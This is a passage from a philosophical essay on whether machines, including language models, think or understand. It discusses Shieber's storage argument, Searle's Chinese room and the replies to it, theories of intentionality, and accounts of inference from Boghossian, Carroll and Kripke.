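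Shieber then asks how much any machine could store. He allows one binary digit for every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, takes the volume of the universe to be at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, and gets 10¹⁸⁴ digits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. By Shannon's estimate, each word of English carries about five binary digits of information, equivalent to a choice among 32 equally likely options. At that rate, there are more possible conversations of about 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak at a normal rate, than the universe could store. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ digits, 800 words would be enough to exceed its capacity.

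Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter, if it existed, might allow the whole table to fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that under current physics, the surface area of a region limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. This lowers the limit for the universe to about 10¹²⁰ digits, too few for even the table with ten choices at each word.

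The weak point of Shieber's argument is its random sample, because nobody draws questions at random from all possible sequences of remarks. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, and a machine with good prepared replies to common questions would do much better on their questions than on a random sample. Shieber recognises part of this problem when he discusses the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine handles well. He also expects a good interrogator to base new questions on earlier answers, which could expose a machine that relies on memorised replies even faster than random sampling.

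The interrogator must also make sure the machine is working alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other, as Jones does with the grandmasters' moves. The program needs almost no storage, and both judges have a sensible conversation.

### Evidence about how the answers come about

Shieber's argument supports Turing's test but departs from behaviourism, because it treats a machine's conversation as evidence of a fact about its inside, namely how much it has to store. Block had made this point in 1981, in reply to Daniel Dennett, who suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described avoiding this explosion as the task of intelligence. Block answered that anyone who accepts Dennett's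 amendment has accepted psychologism, because it sets a condition on how the replies are produced.

A machine that avoids exponential storage may still not think. Block imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to work out which keys you would press in reply to a question. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so a longer conversation need not require exponentially more resources. He thought that while you did philosophy, this computer would only be calculating the paths of particles.

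This verdict is much less secure than Block's verdict on the lookup table. The simulation goes through a counterpart of every stage of your thinking, so a functionalist might well say that it thinks too. Block called the machine only "arguably" unintelligent. He made a similar claim about a robot that simulates a person's psychology, and Shieber reports that Block later said that claim went too far.

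The computer scientist Drew McDermott has defended the lookup table. Proudfoot quotes his view that such a machine could be "computationally equivalent to a very clever program indeed". If this means only that the table and the program would give the same replies, Block can agree, because he set out to describe two systems that behave alike but work differently. An answer to Block would have to show that looking up a reply involves the same kind of processing as working it out.

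Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence of thinking without being what thinking is. Shieber compares one side's idea of intelligence to a cold, which a boy can fake to stay home from school because having a cold means having the germ and not just the cough. He compares the other side's idea to fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake for an hour because speaking it like that is being fluent. Intelligence is not quite like fluency, since we can at least conceive of Block's machine holding the conversation without being intelligent. But Shieber calculates that faking intelligence by storing every reply would fail within minutes against sufficiently varied questions.

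### Retrieved answers in language models

A language model with about 10¹² stored numbers could store a reply to every twelve-word input, but not to every longer one, if each number could hold a complete reply and an interrogator had ten choices at each word. People often ask language models much longer questions about documents that nobody else has seen and get relevant answers, so a model like this cannot be a complete lookup table.

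A model may still retrieve some of its answers. It has plenty of room to store well-known poems, standard proofs and common exam questions with their solutions. The 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers would take up very little of that room, even with the working included, so a model that answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 may have retrieved that answer.

Larger sums are better evidence. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even if each of the model's 10¹² numbers stored the total for a different pair, the chance that a randomly chosen pair was among them would be only about one in 80 million. If a model without a calculator gets twenty such sums right, it almost certainly has a method that works for new numbers. An examiner can easily draw these pairs at random, as Shieber's argument requires. But a pocket calculator would also pass, so passing shows that the model has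 a general method of addition, not that it understands addition.

Most questions used to judge language models are harder to interpret. A problem in law or mathematics may have new wording but closely resemble one with a published solution, and a model might answer it by adapting a memorised solution. One right answer to such a problem is weak evidence of reasoning unless the examiner knows what the training text contained, or alters the problem so that the memorised answer would be wrong. But a system that retrieves something may still be thinking. The pupil probably knows by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and she works out the rest of the sum from there, whereas Block's machine works nothing out.

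## Could a machine carry out every step without understanding any of it?

Block's lookup-table machine doesn't work out its answers, so a defender of the step criterion can agree that it doesn't think and ask for a machine that takes real steps. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle allowed the machine to take any steps its programmers chose and argued that it would still understand nothing.

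The American philosopher John Searle used the example of a program written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't because it stored a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants. According to the position Searle called strong AI, such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer only as a useful tool for studying the mind.

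### The Chinese room

Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He can't read Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the characters he hands out answers, but he doesn't know this. With practice he becomes so good at following the rules that his answers could pass for a Chinese reader's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English. He answers those equally well, but he knows what the words mean.

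His situation is that of the clerk who adds 36 and 59 in a script he cannot read. Turing's paper machine of 1948 was similar, since a person worked a chess programme by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person need not even know that the symbols stand for chess moves. The entry summarises Searle's argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand the language.
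2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand the language.
3. So strong AI is false.

Behind the story lies a more general argument:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to the symbols' shapes.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Form alone is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle illustrated the difference between form and content with the belief that it is raining. The belief is defined by its content, which is true if it is raining and false if it isn't. It has no particular form, because people can express it in any number of sentences. A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2" works only with form, and Searle says it has no idea that "4" means 4.

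Searle's general argument assumes that form is not enough for content. A supporter of strong AI will deny this, so the argument depends on the story of the room for support. Searle uses the story to argue that a person could follow any proposed program without understanding, and he concludes that no program is enough for understanding. Block's point was different: two machines might give the same answers by different methods.

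Some critics distrust our intuitions about such a strange case. To run LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand, a person would have to do roughly two arithmetic operations with each of its 405 billion numbers to produce a single token. At one operation a second, without sleep, that would take more than 25,000 years. Few of us have reliable intuitions about what such a process would bring about. Searle could answer that strong AI attributes understanding to anything that runs the program, at any speed, so a merely possible case is enough to refute it. But the case refutes strong AI only if it contains no understanding, and we are confident that it contains none because we picture a man with a book small enough for him to use.

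### Leibniz's mill and a stadium of students

Gottfried Leibniz used a similar thought experiment in his *Monadology*, two and a half centuries before Searle. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts working on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to any machine.

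The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a visitor to an enlarged brain would see squirts of neurotransmitter at best. If Leibniz's mill shows that machines can't think, it shows the same about brains. Leibniz could accept that conclusion because he did not believe that matter perceives, but Searle could not, because he held that brains produce minds and are themselves a kind of machine. So Searle can't rely only on the fact that no understanding is visible among the parts. He also has to say what brains have that programs lack.

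In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, under the name Dneprov, published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours each student does small calculations on binary numbers and passes the results to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes, much as Searle later would, that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. A reader could instead conclude that the stadium as a whole understood the sentence, although none of the students did.

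### Does the whole system understand?

Searle often heard the systems reply when he gave talks about the room. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also contains the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands the stories. On this view, the man is like a computer's processor, which nobody claims would understand the stories by itself, so what he understands doesn't matter.

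Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He still wouldn't know which character meant "hamburger". Since the whole system would now be inside him, Searle inferred that the system doesn't understand either.

This inference is invalid because parts of a person can do things that the person can't. In an example of Jack Copeland's, reported in the encyclopedia, modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch cricket balls. Most people who catch cricket balls could not solve such an equation or say what a tensor is.

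In what is called the virtual mind reply, the philosopher David Cole supposes that the people outside ask, in Chinese, how tall the person in the room is, where he lives and what he had for breakfast. The answers are not Searle's, since his height and his breakfast have no effect on them. Cole argues that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, with beliefs and memories that come from the program and its data. One program might answer Chinese questions as one character and Korean questions as another, each of whom denies knowing the other's language. The two characters could not be the same mind, so they could not both be the man who runs the program.

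The physicist Roger Penrose enlarged the room to the size of India, with the inhabitants doing the processing. He thought it very implausible that their work would produce a disembodied understanding that none of them was aware of. Cole instead imagines that each of his own nerve cells is conscious and knows that it is squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The cells would mistakenly find it just as implausible that their work produces someone who understands English.

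Searle objected that his critics assumed what they had to prove. He said they credited the system with understanding only because it had the right inputs and outputs and a program in between. On some level of description a stomach also processes information, he said, and nobody thinks it understands anything. A functionalist can reply that the stomach is a poor comparison, because nothing in it is connected with restaurants in the way that the states of Schank's program are. Those states differ according to whether the hamburger in the story was burnt, and the program's answers depend on them. Searle would say that the programmers see this connection but the program doesn't.

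Neither side has proved its case. The man's ignorance doesn't show that nothing in the room understands, and the systems reply's only reason to think that something does is the good answers and the organisation that produces them. Functionalists consider that reason sufficient, but Searle doesn't, because he regards the organisation as only more form.

### A body or a copy of a brain

Researchers at Yale suggested that a computer can't understand the word for a hamburger because it has never come near one. They thought a computer in a robot with cameras, arms and legs could learn by seeing and doing, as a child does, and its symbols would acquire meanings. Searle noted that anyone who makes this robot reply gives up strong AI, because they add causal connections with the world to the program. He also thought the connections made no difference to understanding. If the man sat inside the robot,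 some of the characters he received might come from a camera, and some of those he handed out might move the robot's legs. He wouldn't know this, and would match shapes as before.

Searle is right that anyone who needs the robot to account for understanding has abandoned the claim that a program is sufficient for it. But his second point again infers that the whole system doesn't understand because the man inside it doesn't. That doesn't follow, because a person can know what a hamburger is even though a nerve cell behind their eye doesn't.

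Other critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese reader's brain while she follows the story. In response, Searle replaced the rule book with a set of water pipes. The man opens and closes valves, each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in the reader's brain, and the right answer comes out at the end. Searle found it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand anything. He concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce thoughts. He added that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet and simulated photosynthesis doesn't make sugar.

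However, simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A computer that simulates a clerk adding 36 and 59 prints the correct total, and a program that simulates a chess player can win the game. Functionalists think understanding is like chess in this respect, while Searle thinks it is like rain, which gets nothing wet when a computer simulates it. He would add that the printed total is a number only to the people who read it.

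Searle never identified the causal powers he had in mind. He considered it an empirical question which materials have them, like whether photosynthesis could occur without chlorophyll, and he allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry. He also didn't rule out that engineers might someday build a device with those powers, and he agreed that it would think. The comparison with photosynthesis isn't quite fair, though, because a chemist can test for sugar. We can test for understanding only by looking at a system's behaviour and how its parts are organised, and Searle accepts neither as sufficient.

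Searle's critics combined their proposals into a robot with a simulated brain that behaves just like a person. Searle conceded that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute thoughts to such a robot if we knew nothing more about it, but he said we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He said we attribute thoughts to dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. But a complete account of the nerve cells in a woman's brain would presumably also explain her behaviour without mentioning thoughts, and nobody would infer that she has none. Searle would reply that her nerve cells produce her thoughts, but a defender of the robot can say that whatever runs its program produces its thoughts too.

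The other minds reply is that we judge people by their behaviour too, which is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson. Searle dismissed it as a point about how we detect understanding, and it cannot show that understanding is only behaviour. But it does challenge his treatment of the robot, where he was explaining when we should stop attributing thoughts, because that is a question about evidence.

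### Where the meaning comes from

Thoughts are about things, and philosophers call this property "intentionality". A wish for chocolate is about chocolate, and so is the word "chocolate" on a shopping list. But the word is about chocolate only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Searle believed that our thoughts have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's use or interpretation. He held that a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality, which comes from the people who program and use the machine.

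The philosopher Fred Dretske defended a similar position in *Machines and the Mental* (1985). In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he argued that computers do not even do arithmetic. In his view, they manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings, and the person who uses the computer as an instrument does the calculating.

Suppose someone presses 7, the plus sign and 5 on a calculator, and it displays 12. If its users took each numeral to stand for a power of ten, so that 7 meant ten million and 5 meant a hundred thousand, the same keys and circuits would multiply the two numbers and correctly display the answer as 12, meaning a million million. Whether the calculator is adding or multiplying therefore depends on what its users take the numerals to mean, not on its circuits.

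Numbers are not physical things, so they cannot be inside the pupil's head either, and something else must explain why her internal state is a thought of 7. Dretske answered that symbols acquire meaning of their own through causal connections with what they signify. A thought is about dogs partly because seeing or hearing a dog can cause it. A computer that merely stores the sentence "dogs are animals" lacks such connections. Dretske's objection is therefore less sweeping than Searle's, because a machine with the right connections could meet it.

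In an essay first presented in 1991 and reprinted in Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), the philosopher Larry Hauser objects that Dretske's requirement is too strict. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and roughly how colour is related to sight. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she had never seen or heard, and it would be absurd to say that most of those words meant nothing to her. Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody perceives them. Perhaps a being must be able to count things to mean numbers by its numerals. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, and a calculator can count key presses.

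The examples of Keller and the blind person are persuasive, but Hauser's argument about counting shows less. A car's odometer also counts, in that its display tracks the distance travelled, but few people would conclude that it means numbers by its digits. Either meaning requires so little that even odometers have some, or it requires more than a reliable connection between a sign and the world, in which case Dretske would have to say what else it requires.

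Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He considered a vending machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. A Panamanian quarter-balboa puts it in the same state, because American mints once struck both coins from the same stock. If a drinks company in Panama adopts the machine, the state that used to mean "quarter" comes to mean "quarter-balboa", and a real quarter now counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle would agree about the machine, but Dennett thought that our thoughts also get their meanings from what our inner states are for, with natural selection in place of the drinks company. On this view all intentionality is derived, and we differ from the machine mainly in being more complicated.

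Dennett accepted that, on this view, when natural selection leaves open what a state is for, no further fact settles what the state means, even in a human being. Many philosophers find this incredible, because a person who thinks of a horse seems to be thinking of a horse and not of some indistinguishable animal. But if Dennett was right, the fact that engineers built a machine and users interpret it doesn't show that the machine has no thoughts.

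### Systems that learned from text

The dispute about meaning became practical once programs began to learn from text alone. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an underwater cable that an octopus has tapped. The octopus has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it finds patterns in the messages so well that it can eventually cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

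The example's forecast about performance has held up poorly. Language models now give sensible advice about problems like the bear, having learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange. But their success does not refute the claim about meaning, because Searle had already granted that the man in the room answers every question well.

David Chalmers, who has also defended a version of the virtual mind reply, argues that a being without senses could in principle still think, for example about mathematics. If so, a language model could lack senses and still think about 36 + 59, but it is less clear that it could think about hamburgers. Keller's case supports that possibility a little more, since it suggests that a word's connection with the world can be indirect. But she could touch, taste and smell, and she learned her first words by connecting them with things she felt. Hauser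 himself allows that a being may need perceptual connections for some of its words before any of them can mean anything.

A model trained on text is connected to bears only indirectly, through the people who saw them and wrote about them. A reader who has never seen a platypus also relies on other people when she uses the word, but she has seen other animals. Many current models also process images and sound, which partly meets Dretske's demand. It doesn't answer Searle's objection, because he had already considered a room connected to a camera and argued that the person inside still wouldn't understand.

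*Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, in the newsletter Nonzero, describes Searle's argument as "fatally undermined" by language models. The models do make a difference to functionalists, who could deny that the clerk understands his marks because the marks have so few links to anything else. When a language model processes the word "hamburger", what it computes depends on how people have used the word alongside "bread", "restaurant", "burnt" and thousands of others. A model has far more of these links than Schank's program had, which matters if understanding a word consists in having enough of them. Searle had already answered in 1980 that "all the computer has is more symbols", so no number of links would have changed his mind.

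In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Kristina Šekrst (2026) takes Searle's side. Some developers make a model's answers more accurate by having it criticise and revise them. Šekrst regards this as optimisation without comprehension. She argues that a student who learns from a mistake grasps the principles behind it, whereas a model only adjusts to statistical patterns. Her contrast would be stronger with a test. A student who has grasped a principle can use it on new problems. If a model could do the same after correcting itself, the contrast would be weaker, unless grasping a principle also requires something that no performance reveals.

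### Understanding, reasoning and experience

In 1980 Searle wrote about understanding, but thirty years later he said the room showed that a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". According to the encyclopedia, the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone might believe that a program can create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

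In Searle's room, a series of steps leads from the story of the burnt hamburger to the answer that the customer didn't eat it, and similar steps lead to right answers about other stories. Searle doesn't deny this. These steps count as reasoning if reasoning requires only steps that reliably lead to correct conclusions. But if a reasoner must also see why the conclusion follows, the man in the room is not reasoning about hamburgers, though he may be reasoning about his rules.

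People who believe that thinking requires experience can appeal to the difference between the English stories and the Chinese ones. Searle can tell the difference without an outside observer, because the word "hamburger" makes him think of hamburgers, while the Chinese character brings only a shape to mind. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who has defended Searle against the systems reply, thinks the core of the problem is conscious feeling. The calculator example suggests another argument. The calculator's circuits do not settle whether "7" means seven or ten million, but a pupil who is thinking of seven has no doubt which she means. If causes and purposes always leave such questions open, as Dennett thought, perhaps only conscious thought makes a meaning definite. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the pupil's feeling of certainty might not settle what she means either.

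The opposite case rests on how much of our own thinking happens without our noticing it. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) uses Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to be someone. A system has access consciousness if information is available to many parts of it at once, and a machine could have this without feeling anything. Masley claims that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on either kind, and that where they do, they need only aspects of access consciousness, which current models can replicate. He does not claim that any model has experiences.

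Masley blames the resistance to this idea on a picture he calls folk-Cartesianism, in which a small observer sits inside the head and watches every thought. He points out that before machines, only people and animals lifted things, yet nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. The example shows that a word for something people do can apply to machines without implying a human-like mind. It doesn't show that "think" is more like "lift", which never seemed to require any experience, than like "ache", which clearly does.

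Everyday life provides better evidence that thinking doesn't require experience. A woman tries to remember a name, gives up, and has it come to her an hour later while she is cooking. Something in her must have continued the search, or at least prepared the result, without her awareness. Even while asleep, she believes that Paris is in France. Someone who thinks experience is necessary can reply that the search was not thinking until the name came to mind, and that the belief is hers because she could bring it to mind if woken.

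This reply is consistent, and it limits the examples to showing that a particular piece of thinking need not be conscious while it is happening. Every thinker in the examples is a person who is conscious at other times, so they don't show that something could think without ever being conscious.

Some people make consciousness the criterion of thinking. Hauser answers them much as Turing answered Jefferson, by appealing to our confidence that other people think. This is a good reason not to use consciousness as a test, but thinking might still require consciousness. An objector who accepts this should admit that he doesn't know whether a given machine thinks, instead of being sure that it doesn't.

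Masley worries that people who say AI can't "really" think often go on to conclude that it can't plan, discover anything new or be dangerous. Searle's argument doesn't support this conclusion, because he assumed that the man in the room could answer every question as well as someone who understood it.

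## What makes a series of steps an inference?

Searle and Dretske both denied that a pocket calculator really adds. In the 1991 exchange between Hauser and Rapaport, Larry Hauser found this denial amazing and defended his own calculator, which he called Cal, with a short argument:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. So Cal thinks.

Most people would reject the conclusion that Cal thinks, but both premises sound uncontroversial. We say that a pupil adding 36 and 59 is thinking, and that calculators add. Anyone who accepts both statements but denies that Cal thinks has to claim that Cal calculates only in some lesser sense, because it lacks something the pupil has. Hauser considered four things Cal might lack: consciousness, freedom, meaning and unity.

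People often object that a calculator only does what we tell it to. Hauser answered that we can know at most that our own calculating is free, not anyone else's, and that we know even this only if introspection is reliable. William Rapaport, commenting on Hauser's essay, added that calculators do some things nobody told them to. On many, entering a number, pressing × and then pressing = repeatedly gives the number's successive powers, though the manual often doesn't mention it.

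Hauser used "unity" to mean having enough different mental abilities that work together. Cal does arithmetic and nothing else, so requiring unity would exclude it. But suppose that a laptop, which he called Sparky, runs the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also do other things. Hauser thought it was enough that a person could carry out Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating if he did. The clerk who adds in a script he cannot read challenges the claim that such a person would be calculating. He carries out a procedure for addition by hand, but Hauser's opponents would say that he is only copying marks according to a book.

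Rapaport thought Hauser was right in one sense of "think" and wrong in another. In a minimal sense, something thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Cal does, but Rapaport found this no more astounding than the claim that thermostats have beliefs. In a maximal sense, something thinks only if it has all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass Turing's test, and calculating alone falls far short of that. Hauser replied that the word has only one sense here. He argued that Lake Michigan contains more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense, and that his cat has desires although she would fail Turing's test. He has a point about the cat, but the comparison with water assumes that Cal and the pupil have the same ability, and they may not.

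Rapaport also asked how simple a calculator could become. It might be a machine that adds only 2 and 3, a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on the front and "5" on the back, or a sheet of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". He was tempted to draw the line between devices that run a program and static things such as reference books. The machine that stores 8,100 sums doesn't fall clearly on either side, because it runs a program, but only to find the right entry in a reference book.

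### When one thought leads to another

When the pupil goes from "6 and 9 make 15" to writing the 5 and carrying the 1, she seems to draw a conclusion. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, asks what drawing a conclusion involves. In his example, a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

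Thoughts follow one another for all sorts of reasons, so thinking the premises and then the conclusion isn't enough for an inference. Nor is it enough that the earlier thoughts cause the later one. Boghossian borrows a case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief that his shirt has a stain, but he didn't infer one from the other. Even when one thought directly causes another, the step may not be an inference. In another example, whenever a habitually depressed man thinks that he is having fun, this immediately makes him think how much suffering there is in the world, but he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

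Causation between steps is therefore not enough to show that a machine infers. In a language model, earlier tokens affect later ones whether the model is drawing conclusions or its text is drifting from topic to topic, as the depressed man's thoughts do.

### The Tortoise's notebook

Perhaps the depressed man lacks a further thought, namely that his first thought supports his second. In 1895 Lewis Carroll showed what goes wrong if this further thought has to be another premise. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two statements:

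A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

He does not yet accept the conclusion:

Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the Tortoise can accept C without accepting Z, so Achilles asks him to accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, and he still hasn't accepted Z.

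According to *Inferential Seemings*, a natural lesson is that someone who appreciates that A and B support Z must be able to infer Z from A and B alone, without C as a premise. At some point the reasoner has to stop adding premises and draw the conclusion.

A computer is built to do this. Its programmers can store any number of statements in it, but it prints Z only because its circuits carry out an operation on them, and that operation is not itself a stored statement. Likewise, a language model can write out the rule it is supposedly applying, but the written rule can't produce the next word without the model's computation. Carroll's regress therefore defeats any theory, of people or of machines, that requires a new premise for every step, but it is not an objection to machines in particular.

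### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian still thinks that the depressed man's transition lacks something. According to his taking condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He finds this idea in the work of the logician Gottlob Frege. He argues that reasoning is something a person does to work out what follows from their beliefs.

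The condition also explains how a mathematician's reasoning differs from a scientist's. If someone points out that the premises don't guarantee the conclusion, the mathematician should worry, but the scientist need not if she took her evidence only to make the conclusion likely. And it explains why nobody seems able to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. An ordinary person can't take the axioms to support the theorem without going through a proof.

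It is difficult to say what "taking" is. If it is a belief about premises and conclusions, small children probably can't reason. Boghossian imagines a boy called Luke, who is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and decides that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke has presumably never thought about premises. If taking is only the belief that the conclusion is true if the premises are, that belief becomes another premise, as in the dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, and the reasoner then needs a further belief to connect the premises to the conclusion, and so on without end.

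The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, argued that robots cannot reason because they can't ask themselves whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. This standard would exclude Luke too, unless he can ask himself such questions. A language model can at least write the question down and answer it.

Another suggestion is that the man with the wet streets took the rain as his reason if he would mention it when asked. Boghossian rejects this because a reason must have helped cause the belief, and what a person would say afterwards can only be evidence that it did. Likewise, Claude's report that it carried the 1 can only be evidence that it did so.

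The philosopher John Broome describes reasoning as an operation on the contents of one's beliefs. The reasoner constructs the conclusion by applying a rule to the contents of her premises, and she is active throughout. Boghossian finds this account attractive, partly because a rule covers new cases. Someone who can infer that the streets are wet can also infer, from premises of the same form, that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, even if she hardly knows what these physics terms mean.

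But following a rule seems to require inference. Boghossian imagines someone whose rule is to answer every email at once. She has to recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it now. If inferring always requires following a rule, and following a rule always requires inferring, no one could do either without having already done the other. Boghossian doesn't think a mere disposition to move from one thought to another could replace the rule, because the depressed man has such a disposition without inferring.

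Broome explains rule-following by saying that a reasoner who believes the premises must be disposed to believe the conclusion, and that this must also seem right to her. The pupil who has carried the 1 is disposed to write 95, and 95 seems right to her, whereas 85 would not. This distinguishes her from the depressed man if, as one may suppose, the thought of suffering just comes to him without seeming to be the right conclusion to draw.

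Broome's condition is hard to apply to a machine. A language model may give the answer 95 a probability close to 1, or correct itself after writing 85. Someone who regards "seeming right" as a kind of experience won't accept a probability or a correction as a substitute, but those who think it means being ready to stand by a step or revise it have less reason to exclude the model.

### Inferring without knowing why

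Partly because of these difficulties, Boghossian concludes that nobody can analyse inference into anything simpler. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, conclude instead that the condition is false. They ask what could make it rational to take some premises to support a conclusion. A detective who infers from the fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it would need to believe that these fingerprints support this conclusion. She would ordinarily infer this from a general principle about fingerprints, and by the taking condition that inference would need another belief of the same kind.

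The best argument for the condition may be that it would be strange to infer from your horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes don't support such conclusions. Hlobil emphasises this strangeness in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, though he too criticises Boghossian's account. McHugh and Way reply that we can call such a person irrational without supposing that everyone who infers has a positive view about support. They accept the weaker claims that a reasoner treats her premises as if they supported her conclusion, even if she has no thought about support, and that she is irrational if she draws the conclusion while believing that they don't support it.

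Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that automatic processes the thinker is unaware of could not satisfy the taking condition, and wants to drop the condition for that reason. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, describes people who infer without knowing what they are responding to. A woman in a post office queue listens to the clerk, and it strikes her that he is kind. She is responding to his tone of voice, his face and the way he handles the parcels, but she couldn't say so. A man who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that it is yucky. He doesn't know that he has been affected by the salt and grease, some arguments against eating meat, and the fact that someone he dislikes loves pepperoni.

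Siegel counts both cases as inferences because each conclusion is well or badly founded depending on what led to it. An enemy's taste, for example, is a poor reason to reject a pizza. Boghossian could answer that he meant only reasoning in which the thinker can become aware of why she moves from one belief to another. But then his condition applies only to one careful kind of reasoning, and a machine need not meet it to infer. If all inference required it, the woman in the post office would not be inferring either.

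Siegel's criterion is not easy for machines to meet, because a conclusion can be badly founded only if something believes or accepts it. A thermometer may give a false reading because someone has held a match near it, but nobody calls the reading badly founded. A language model may likewise produce a false answer because it was given a false statement, but that alone does not make the answer badly founded, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything.

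### Plus and quus

If a reasoner follows rules, there should be a fact about which rules she follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke questioned this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented an operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose the pupil has so far added only numbers below 57, and today she is asked for 36 + 59 and answers 95. A sceptic tells her this is wrong, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, and 36 quus 59 is 5. All her earlier sums fit both addition and quus.

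She can't refute him by repeating what her teacher told her. If she learned to add by counting two heaps together, he can suggest that by "count" she has also always meant something that differs from our counting for large heaps. Her dispositions don't settle the matter either. She is disposed to write 95, but she is also disposed to forget the carried 1 when she is tired, and forgetting is not part of her rule. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished adding them, so she has no disposition to give their sum, even though they have one.

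Kripke argued that the problem also arises for machines, even though we can look inside them. A calculator with an eight-digit display gives an error message for 99,999,999 + 1, and one with a flat battery gives no answer. We say that both add, and attribute the missing answers to limits and faults, because we know what their makers intended.

Looking inside the machine does help somewhat. A circuit that works column by column treats 59 like any other number, whereas a quus machine would need an extra part that checks for 57. Kripke would say this makes addition the simpler description of the circuit but doesn't show which rule the circuit follows. The machine that stores 8,100 sums doesn't provide even this evidence, because its entries fit any operation that agrees with addition for two-digit numbers, and the way it looks them up gives no reason to prefer one such operation over another.

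A language model that gets ten-digit sums right and forty-digit sums wrong may be adding badly or following a different rule perfectly. The same is true of a pupil who gets short sums right and long ones wrong. Kripke's argument therefore can't show that machines don't add unless it also shows that people don't. His own solution was, roughly, that we say a person means addition when her answers agree with her community's, and a machine's answers can agree with ours too.

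### The parrot that says "red"

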